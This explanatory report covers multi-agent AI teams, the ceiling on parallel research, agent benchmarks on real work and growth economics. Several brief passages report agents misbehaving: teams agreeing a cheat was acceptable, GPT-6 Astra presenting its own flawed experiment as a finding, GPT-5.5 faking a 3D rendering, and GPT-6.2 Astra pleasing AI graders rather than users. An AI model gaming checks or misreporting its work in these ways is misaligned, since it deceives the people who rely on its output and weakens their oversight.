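Copies of one model tend to start with the same ideas, so they often repeat each other's work. In early 2026, Anthropic had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. The agents worked well in parallel while the compiler was failing many small tests, because each agent could pick a different one. But compiling the Linux operating system was one large job, and the agents all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes. Anthropic got them working in parallel again by having each agent compile a random selection of Linux's files with the new compiler and the rest with an existing one, which gave each agent different bugs to find.

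Copies of a model also share blind spots. If five independent reviewers each miss a certain error 20% of the time, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But five copies of one model can miss it as often as a single copy would if they all miss it for the same reason.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described failures of this kind in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which covers the start of April. Large groups of agents sometimes became convinced of something false, such as that a task was impossible. In other cases, all the agents agreed that a cheat was acceptable or that nobody could remove it. Adding a person, even one who knew little about the project, helped substantially.

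Greenblatt also observed that agents delegated badly. An orchestrator would give overly specific instructions based on guesses about details that the subagent could have worked out itself. Or it would assume that the subagent had information that only the orchestrator had seen. Greenblatt attributed this to developers not targeting their training well at running large groups of agents. These are one practitioner's impressions rather than measurements. Despite these problems, Greenblatt thought that on tasks that are easy to check, agents could often do what would take the best human experts months, because they could see what had failed and try again.

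Someone also has to check and combine what the agents produce. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a research area, access to the literature and computing tools, and instructions to keep making progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and proofs that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review. The researchers had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Twice as many agents would mostly have produced more work waiting for review.

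This limit applies less to mathematics, because computers can check formal proofs. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines of code. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians had used proof-checking programs to verify every step by the day after the proof was released.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

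Many reports of successful teams compare a team with a single agent that used far fewer tokens. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a 2025 system in which a lead agent sends subagents to search different sources at the same time. ZenML reports that a team of Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone in Anthropic's internal tests. However, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, and the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Much of the team's advantage may have come from using more tokens.

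Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a fairer comparison by giving a team and a single agent the same total allowance of reasoning rounds, so each member of a team got fewer. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in teams of up to four, on six sets of tasks. They tried four kinds of team: agents that worked separately, agents that discussed the task as equals, agents directed by an orchestrator, and a mixture of the last two.

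| Type of task | Single agent's success | Best type of team | Change across the four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

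Working in a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all the tasks and types of team. The large gains in finance came from work that divides naturally. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at the effect on operations.

The Minecraft tasks have steps that depend on each other. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another did the crafting, and a third checked an inventory that all of them could already see. The agents used so much of their allowance on messages that they had too little left for the task.

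Extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could succeed on more than about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern lasts, better models will make teams less useful on any given kind of work, though people will probably also give agents harder work. The 45% threshold may not apply to the models of late 2026, which are much stronger. Even in the study, the statistical model that produced the threshold explained only about 37% of the variation in results.

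*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper, compared one agent, four agents working separately, and a team of four that could see each other's solutions, with the same total spending on tokens in each case. The four separate agents scored 21% higher than the single agent on a programming-contest problem and 10% higher on another optimisation problem. Their program for a simulated processor also ran in 14% fewer cycles. They did no better than the single agent at improving the training of a small language model.

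All three arrangements eventually stalled. As the record of past attempts grew, the agents made smaller changes and reasoned less about each one. On the contest problem, the team's edits shrank from about 150 lines to about 30. Tan and colleagues therefore had the agents periodically discard everything except the best solution so far. From a stalled position, a team that discarded its record gained 9.2% for about $15, while a team that kept it gained 1.4% for about $25.

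A single agent without memory improved the score by 4.5% for $3.44. The team achieved about twice the improvement at more than four times the cost, although the runs varied a lot and started from different scores.

Results on training small language models are mixed. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents organised themselves into three teams, which worked on the model's architecture, training schedule and optimiser. They found seven improvements in 93 experiments, while a single agent found none in 100. One of the seven only recalibrated the starting score, and the teams' final result was about half a percent better than the single agent's. The comparison matches the number of experiments but not the number of tokens the agents used to plan and discuss them.

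### A hundred agents on one problem

Instead of dividing a problem, a company can give all of it to every agent and keep the best answer. This needs an automatic way to score the answers, and the returns fall quickly. If the agents' scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N is

best score = μ + σ·a(N)

where a(N) is about 1.5 for ten agents, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. For large N, it grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N).

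*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured these returns on 12 tasks, including formal proofs, software attacks and faster programs for AI chips. Each agent ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, for up to 12 hours. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. From those figures, the formula predicts about 70 points for the best of ten agents, and the measured score was 69.1. It predicts about 82 for the best of 100 and 90 for the best of 1,000. By the same formula, doubling from 100 agents to 200 would add less than three points.

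Agents did better in small teams than working separately. Wang and colleagues let teams of ten share notes on a forum, with no manager and no assigned roles. On the same task, an average team scored 79.0, about ten points above the best of ten separate agents. Over all 12 tasks, the best of ten such teams scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 separate agents. The largest gain was in formalising a difficult proof, where the best score rose from 19.0 to 54.8 out of 100.

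On the four tasks where the researchers put all 100 agents in one team, that team scored lower than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%. Members of a team copy whatever seems to be working. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team build on a good idea, but in a large team it leaves too few agents looking for a better one. The evidence on very large teams is weak, with at most five runs for each size. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index also left out older posts that members had already read, so difficulty finding those posts may explain part of the decline.

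Giving each agent more time hardly helped. On the machine-learning task, doubling the session from six hours to 12 raised the average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for six hours each, which is also 12 agent-hours, scored 5.4 points higher than one agent working for six hours.

### Whether agents have got better at delegating

The evidence since Greenblatt's observations in April is mixed. Wang and colleagues also tried teams in which an orchestrator assigned the work and the other agents could not talk to each other. These teams did worse than separate agents on all three reported tasks. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team with a forum scored 76.5. Agents in the managed teams had to wait for the orchestrator, and they learned of each other's discoveries only if the orchestrator passed them on.

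A different kind of leader did better in an October study, *AReaL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026). This leader chose a speciality for each research agent and advised it during the work. Every agent still worked on the whole problem, so the leader did not have to divide it. When the leader passed on a finding, it was meant to include the conditions under which the finding had been tested and what remained uncertain. It could pass an unsolved problem to only one other agent, so that a doubtful diagnosis would not distract the whole team.

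Teams of agents that specialised and shared findings wrote programs for AI chips that ran with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than those from agents working independently. In all seven comparisons, they also beat teams that shared findings but didn't specialise.

Zhou and colleagues changed the instructions and the flow of information but did not retrain the models. Their method mostly avoids the failures that Greenblatt described, since the lead agent never has to write a narrow assignment for another agent that lacks its context. Training an orchestrator to delegate, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5, addresses those failures more directly. So far, the evidence that developers have learned to work around bad delegation is stronger than the evidence that models have stopped doing it.

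### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The largest team effort of 2026 was far bigger than any of these experiments. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth force acts on the fluid. The agents took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Checking the proof formally took another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

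If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total, about a century for one agent running nonstop. They sent one message for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, so most of their effort went into working rather than communicating.

OpenAI's researchers did some of the coordination themselves. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and gave them to the others. They also moved agents from other problems to this one once it looked promising. Keeping groups apart and then sharing the best ideas resembles what worked for Wang and colleagues, but on a much larger scale.

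The run shows that thousands of agents can solve a problem together, but not how many were needed, because OpenAI didn't give the same problem to 1,000 agents or to 100. The larger group could also build on the solution to a related problem about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents had solved in about 50 hours.

Other major results took far fewer agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how a Claude model proved in August that more than 66% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie where the hypothesis places them. The previous best was about 42%. The model coordinated about 60 subagents and wrote 31 million tokens, roughly 1/4,000 as many as OpenAI's agents wrote. The problems and models were different, so the ratio is weak evidence about the best team size, but the proof suggests that a difficult result does not always need a huge team.

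### A ceiling on parallel research

Premise 4 is hard to satisfy in research, because a second team that invents the same algorithm adds almost nothing, whereas a second identical factory doubles the number of robots made. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, builds a theory of growth on this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

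In the standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. At any moment, today's tools allow only so much research effort to be useful at once:

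effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, parallel ceiling)

Trammell calls whatever raises the ceiling *parallelization technology*. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. Better software for coordinating agents would also count.

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 AI researchers and could make use of at most 10,000. If the number of researchers quadruples every year and the limit doubles, the company reaches the limit after a little more than three years. From then on, adding more researchers contributes nothing, and progress depends on how fast the limit rises.

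Trammell distinguishes three cases.

1. The ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort. The standard models then hold, and research that would have accelerated without limit still does.
2. The ceiling rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier. Progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly.
3. The ceiling rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

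This matters most for the software feedback loop, in which AI researchers find ways to run more AI researchers on the same chips. To judge whether that loop would explode, people usually compare past improvements in algorithms with past growth in research inputs. If Trammell is right, they also need to know how fast the ceiling rises, which hardly anyone has tried to measure.

Experiments whose steps must happen in a fixed order partly limit the speedup from adding agents. With more chips, a company can train more models at once, but each training run must still complete its steps in order. Physical experiments also need equipment for every parallel test. In *ENPIRE* (2026), agents that each controlled a robot shared their code, and larger groups found a good control program much sooner, but each additional agent needed another robot.

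The rest of the ceiling comes from coordination, where AI agents have a large advantage over people. A new human colleague needs months or years to learn a field and a project, while a new AI instance can start with the same weights and context as an existing one and read every experiment log immediately. Trammell accepts this and expects automation to raise the ceiling sharply, but only once. A fast-growing population of agents could still reach the higher ceiling.

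The team experiments also suggest that easy sharing helps less than it seems to. In the study by Wang and colleagues, sharing improved small teams but probably drew large ones towards a single solution. Tan and colleagues got more from their agents by deleting most of what the agents remembered. Copies with identical weights and records are easy to coordinate partly because they think alike, but this also makes them likely to overlook the same ideas. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train AI researchers that differ from each other more than people do, which would again raise the limit on what adding agents can achieve.

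Trammell also points out that automation can speed up research without adding researchers. Each instance can become more capable, for example, which the ceiling on parallel work does not directly limit. Wang and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat an average team of ten smaller agents at formalising the difficult proof, though eight such teams did slightly better than five GPT-5.6 Sol agents for the same money.

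### Measuring the ceiling

Trammell proposes an experiment to find how many agents can usefully work on one problem at once. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure each group's progress over a fixed period. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better scaffolds and coordination tools would show how far investment can raise that limit. The fixed period matters because research also slows as the easy improvements run out, and a longer test would mix the two effects.

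Nobody appears to have run exactly this experiment, although several research groups have come close. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous runs on a NanoGPT problem, but it compares 18 models rather than different numbers of agents. METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents. In its NanoGPT example, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. That method varies spending, which could go to one agent working for a long time or to many working briefly.

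The study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They fixed the time at 12 hours and varied the number of agents from one to 100. When the agents worked as a single team with a shared forum, the best team size was below 100 on all four tasks where they tried large teams. When they split the same agents into teams of ten, the results were still improving at 100 agents. A simple change in organisation therefore raised the number of agents that could usefully work on a task, as Trammell's theory allows.

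These results come from a small model on tasks with automatic scores, so they don't show where the ceiling is for frontier models doing open-ended AI research. To find it, researchers would have to run groups of agents of different sizes on the same problem, each more than once. A single run with 10,000 agents can cost millions of dollars.

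## Which kinds of work the new agents can take over

A company can use extra agents to do more of a job that agents already do, or to take over a job that people still do. Doing more of the same job takes only more copies of the same agent, but each added copy contributes less as the backlog shrinks. Automation spreads through the economy only when agents move into new jobs.

The past suggests that this difference matters a great deal. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) divided American production into tasks and estimated when machines took over each one. They calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks, growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra workers and machines do not explain) between 1950 and 2023 would have been about 87% lower. The figure is rough, because they dated the automation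 of tasks by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement". Still, a large effect makes sense, because a faster adding machine is worth little to a firm that already gets its sums done on time.

### What a builder needs in a new field

The builder of the invoicing agent had data, access to the order database, written procedures and known results to test against. Many jobs lack at least one of these. Written procedures are often the weakest of the four, because experienced workers rely on *tacit knowledge*, things they know but have never written down, such as which supplier sends a duplicate bill every December.

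Agents struggle to put knowledge together even when it is in the files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes the AA-Briefcase test, which uses thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data exports to recreate projects that last several weeks. Claude Fable 5 did best, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria. Fable 5 has since had two successors, so the best result is probably now higher than 3%.

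Software suits the new agents best. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (Hindustan Times) reports that an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with windows, a login screen and permanent file storage. The agents could run their code at any time to see whether it worked, without waiting for a customer's response or a court's decision. But automatic tests miss some of what makes software good. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the people who maintain the projects in SWE-bench would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept.

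In law and accounting, it may take years to find out whether a piece of work was correct. Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 tax returns and the tax authority audits 1% of them two years later. The builder then has 100 results to learn from, while a programming agent could get that many from a set of tests in minutes. Until the audits, a return with a mistaken deduction looks much like a correct one. Client files are also confidential, so the builder may never see enough old cases to make its own test.

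Developers can avoid some of the delay by paying professionals to write the grading criteria in advance. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, in which a model must find the relevant facts across several documents and meet every requirement of a detailed brief. One material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score to zero. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2, and a version configured for lawyers did even better. Benchmarks like this cover mistakes that a lawyer would notice on reading the document, but they are much less useful for catching a weak contract clause when nobody discovers the weakness until the other side sues.

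Physical work needs a machine as well as a model. The models are improving fast. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-arm robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and it beat most AI systems that developers had built specifically for robots. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's description of the model using real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. But a company that wants fifty agents to repair boilers also has to buy fifty robots and get them to the boilers. Physical mistakes, such as flooding a kitchen, are also harder to undo than programming mistakes, which an agent can reverse by restoring the previous version of a file.

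### How agents do on real work

Most benchmarks come with clear instructions and a marking scheme, which a new job may lack. To get closer to ordinary employment, Epoch AI tried giving agents its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that all six models in the November 2026 round fell short of the standard for employees, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

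According to Stewart, the October round gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the graders used the criteria they would use for an employee, and that a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

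The agents did better at coding and data analysis, and worst at tasks that needed judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment but gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's house style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

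A score of 65% does not mean that the agents saved 65% of the work. Some criteria are much easier to meet than others, and an employee still has to find the faults in the rest. In the faulty experiment, for example, nothing crashed and the report contained plausible numbers, so a manager who didn't look into the empty answers might have published it.

Agents have already taken over some work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that agents have mastered keeps the test difficult, but average scores could then stay flat even as agents take over more tasks. The number of tasks removed may be a better measure of how much work agents have taken over, though 11 tasks from one research organisation are a small sample.

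The Remote Labor Index covers paid work in more occupations, including architecture, video editing, audio production and web development. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare an agent's result with a paid freelancer's work on the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index first appeared. About eight months later, Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

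Better scaffolds explain part of that rise. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the newer agents have up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticises the work as a demanding client would. A sixfold rise in eight months is still fast, but that pace seems unlikely to continue, because another sixfold rise would take the rate to about 100% and the remaining projects are presumably harder.

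The Remote Labor Index has to use human evaluators, because an AI judge has many of the same weaknesses as the agents. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering of a 3D model, and evaluators had to open the model and inspect its geometry to notice. An agent that builds other agents would have the same trouble checking their work in a field where it can't do the work itself.

Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than jobs because they come with a brief, which an employee often has to work out. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but think its tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that agents could replace a whole profession.

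### How much the remaining tasks hold back output

If agents take over most tasks but not all, the economy may still depend on the tasks that people do, which economists call *weak links*. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like ingredients in a recipe, and extra flour is useless without more eggs. A higher σ allows more substitution. As long as σ is below 1, every task remains essential. Jones and Tonetti write total output as

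Y = (∫ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i and the integral adds up all the tasks. When σ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so a task with unlimited output adds nothing to the integral and the other tasks alone determine the total.

Suppose people do all the tasks at first, and all tasks matter equally. Agents then make a share f of them unlimited, and the people who used to do them move to the rest. Each remaining task now gets 1/(1 − f) times as many workers, and total output rises by at most a factor of

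(1 − f)^(1/(σ − 1))

| Share of tasks that becomes unlimited (f) | As σ approaches 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. Their main evidence is a large body of research on how easily machines substitute for workers, whose estimates mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. In their model, those estimates are an upper limit on σ, because they include the effect of machines taking over new tasks.

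The ceilings are high when 90% of tasks are automated. An economy growing by 30% a year would need more than 12 years to become 27 times larger, so weak links alone would not rule out a long period of explosive growth. The ceilings also rise as agents take over more tasks. At σ = 0.3, each halving of the share left to people multiplies the ceiling by 2.7.

Adding agents to tasks they already do has a much smaller effect once the output of those tasks is plentiful. With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.3, a 100-fold increase in the output of those tasks would raise total output 26.4-fold, and a 1,000-fold increase would raise it 26.8-fold. In this model, making ten times as many copies of the agents to do the same tasks would therefore add less than 2% to total output, while building agents that can take over half of the remaining tasks could more than double it.

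These ceilings assume that people whose work is automated can move to the remaining jobs. If the accountants replaced by agents could not do any of those jobs, the ceiling for f = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 would be 10 instead of 100, and the gain in output would shrink to nothing as σ approached zero. Retraining an accountant as a nurse takes years, so actual output could stay well below these ceilings for a long time.

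In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes these bottlenecks.

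The most direct reply, which Bayesian Investor makes in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), is that the elasticity stops mattering once no weak links are left. Historically, machines have taken over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, automating nine tenths of the tasks that people still do would take 114 years, compared with about ten years at a rate of 20%. Bayesian Investor thinks the disagreement is about how general AI will be. Previous machines mostly did one kind of work each, so the past rate would be a poor guide to a system that could learn any job.

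The disagreement between the two sides depends mainly on how quickly agents can take over the last tenth of the tasks, and much less on whether σ is 0.3 or 0.5. People may choose to keep some of that work. Most would probably want a human to decide what a company should make or whom a court should convict, even if an agent could decide equally well.

### Whether agents can skip the slow part

Forecasters who expect very fast growth often start with AI research, because agents could improve it entirely inside data centres. Ege Erdil thinks the growth that matters will come from other kinds of work. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?* quotes his argument that AI revenue can keep growing quickly only if agents automate many kinds of work and the economy reinvests the proceeds in chips, equipment and higher productivity. On this view, a breakthrough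 in AI research would not remove the need to build factories and power stations.

Physical investment has never grown as fast as forecasts of explosive growth require. At its fastest, South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13.2% a year, a rate that would double it in about five and a half years. At 30% a year, it would double in less than three.

The engineer who replied to Erdil questions whether past rates are a real limit. Much of the cost of complex equipment is skilled labour in its supply chain. A medical MRI scanner can cost more than $1 million, largely because its magnet requires specialised equipment that manufacturers make in small numbers. If agents made skilled labour nearly free, such machines could become far cheaper. Energy need not be the limit either, because within about a year a solar panel produces as much energy as it took to make.

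This argument is a good reply to the claim that building things must be slow. But some of the skilled labour needed to make a magnet is manual, and agents would need robots to replace it. Cheap equipment would therefore result from broad automation, so Erdil could accept most of the argument and still maintain that agents have to learn many trades first.

Reed doubts that AI research can teach them those trades. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and Reed expects a "Goodhart Singularity" in which isolated AI researchers raise test scores without getting much better at anything outside the data centre. Reed argues that models get good at what they practise, and the internet contains very little practice material for most jobs. Programming is the exception because the internet contains the code itself. For running a company or negotiating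 a treaty, it mostly has advice and commentary, and training on that is like teaching a chess program from commentary without any games.

Reed considers three ways around this and rejects them all.

- *Learning from less data.* A model that needs a thousandth as many examples still learns nothing from a field where no examples exist.
- *Simulation.* AI researchers cannot judge whether a simulated restaurant is realistic if they have never run one. Customers' preferences may not exist in any dataset until someone offers them a real product.
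- *Learning on the job.* A model that learned as it worked could enter a field knowing little about it. To develop such a model, though, researchers would need a wide range of real problems to test it on.

Reed's answer to simulation is the strongest of the three, and there are already signs of the problem. Mowshowitz finds in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which is not always what the user wanted.

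The argument about learning on the job is weaker. AI companies have data from many fields, so they could train a model on some of them and test how fast it learns the others. That would be a reasonable test of learning, though it would not prove that the model could run a restaurant. Fable 5.2's jump in robotics is also evidence against Reed, who wrote in May. Anthropic attributes some of the model's robot skills to tasks that it never explicitly trained the model to do. This is more transfer than one would expect from Reed's account, although one case does not establish a general ability and RoboDojo is a simulation with clear goals.

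Training agents for one field at a time might also be quicker than it sounds. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that sells training exercises for AI models. An engineer there spends about a week building an exercise to fix a single weakness. At $120 an hour, 10,000 such exercises would cost about $48 million, which is little for a company that spends billions on chips. Agents could also build some of the exercises. The expensive part is getting access to fields where the data belong to customers or where nobody has recorded the work.

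Reed accepts that deploying agents throughout the economy, as customers are already doing, would supply the missing experience. Agents have an advantage over human apprentices because once a model has learned a job in one firm, its developer can use the lessons in every later copy, if the firm agrees to share them. Broad automation could then be fast by historical standards, but it would depend on customers agreeing to contracts and adopting agents, which happens much more slowly than agents can copy themselves.

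### Is there enough work for them?

Li and Bye's estimate allows for 33 million to 170 million frontier agents. If agents took over 16% of the work of America's 100 million knowledge workers, roughly the rate for freelance projects, fewer than 4 million could do it by running nonstop at human speed. Repeated attempts would raise that number, though agents' greater speed would lower it. Other countries would add several times as much work, but using hundreds of millions of agents would still require many more kinds of work or a lot of work that nobody pays for today.

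Some of that new work will appear as prices fall. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how Ethan Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take at most 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Paying a person to read them all would probably cost more than such a newsletter could earn. But rivals could copy the newsletter as easily as an invoicing agent, and its price would soon fall.

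A technology can be used much more and still earn a smaller share of income, as computers have. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. A σ below 1 would produce this result. At σ = 0.3, halving the price of a task raises its use by only about 23% relative to other tasks, so relative spending on it falls by 38%. If demand for agents' work behaves the same way, agents will need a steady supply of new tasks to keep their share of income.

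The most expensive models have a narrower market. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, state that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. They expect the benefits of AI to become more concentrated. Their benchmark covers 11 fields where they think frontier models are worth most, including chip design, finance and law, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3% across the 206 tasks. Safety filters lower the scores somewhat by blocking work in biology and cybersecurity, but agents still fail most of the tasks in the fields where customers are most likely to pay for them. Demand in those fields could grow a lot if the models improve. Agents are already good enough for simpler work such as invoicing, where cheaper models will probably take most of the business.

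## Whether agents can expand the supply of compute or need less of it

Even with enough work for hundreds of millions of agents, companies can increase the number they run only as fast as chip supply and software efficiency grow. For automation to sustain its own growth, agents have to speed up the growth of at least one of these, through better software, better chip designs or investment in more chips. These routes differ most in how soon the agents' work lets companies run more agents.

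| What agents improve | Rough delay before more agents can run | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Days to months | Experiments, and often training a new model |
| Chip designs | One to three years | Design, prototypes, testing and starting production |
| The number of chips | Two to ten years | Building factories, data centres, power stations and power lines |

### The software loop on fixed chips

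Suppose a company's stock of chips never changes and agents do all of its AI research. Let A be the quality of its software, measured by the number of research agents the chips can run relative to today. If an improvement halves the computation each agent needs, A rises from 1 to 2 and the company can run twice as many research agents.

Two opposing effects then change the pace of research. Having A times as many researchers multiplies the pace by A^λ, where λ is the return to more research. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, λ is 1. If they partly repeat each other's work, it is lower. But the researchers also use up the easiest ideas, which divides the pace by A^β, where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The result is

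growth rate of A = g₀ · A^(λ − β)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. If λ equals β, the two effects cancel and A grows exponentially. If λ is larger, growth accelerates. If β is larger, A keeps rising but its growth rate falls.

With λ − β = 0.2, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.149), so the next doubling takes 13% less time. The times form a geometric series, so any number of doublings takes less than about 7.7 times as long as the first (1 / (1 − 0.871)). With λ − β = −0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

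| λ − β | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 21 months | 42 months | 20 years |

Ten doublings would let the same chips run about 1,000 times as many agents, so even the slowest case is a large change. Whether growth explodes depends on a small difference between λ and β, neither of which has been measured well. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, cites earlier work that found λ may exceed β, though the evidence was imperfect and varied by field.

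In the accelerating case, under the formula, A passes every finite value before the end of the eighth year. Real growth would slow before then. The twentieth doubling would take only 26 days, but training a large model can take months, and a company can't run agents on it until training is finished. Software improvement also has a limit, since even the best program needs some computation to run an agent. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) say the outcome depends on the distance to such limits, the returns to research, and how much automation speeds up research at the start. They estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one.

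Their estimate applies to AI that can do all of AI research. Today's agents still struggle to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. Even if they could, a company might have more researchers than it could usefully employ at once, as Trammell's work on parallel research suggests.

### What algorithms and compute have contributed

The loop of agents building agents can't go far unless better software can replace a lot of computation. Evidence from recent models suggests that it can. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each.

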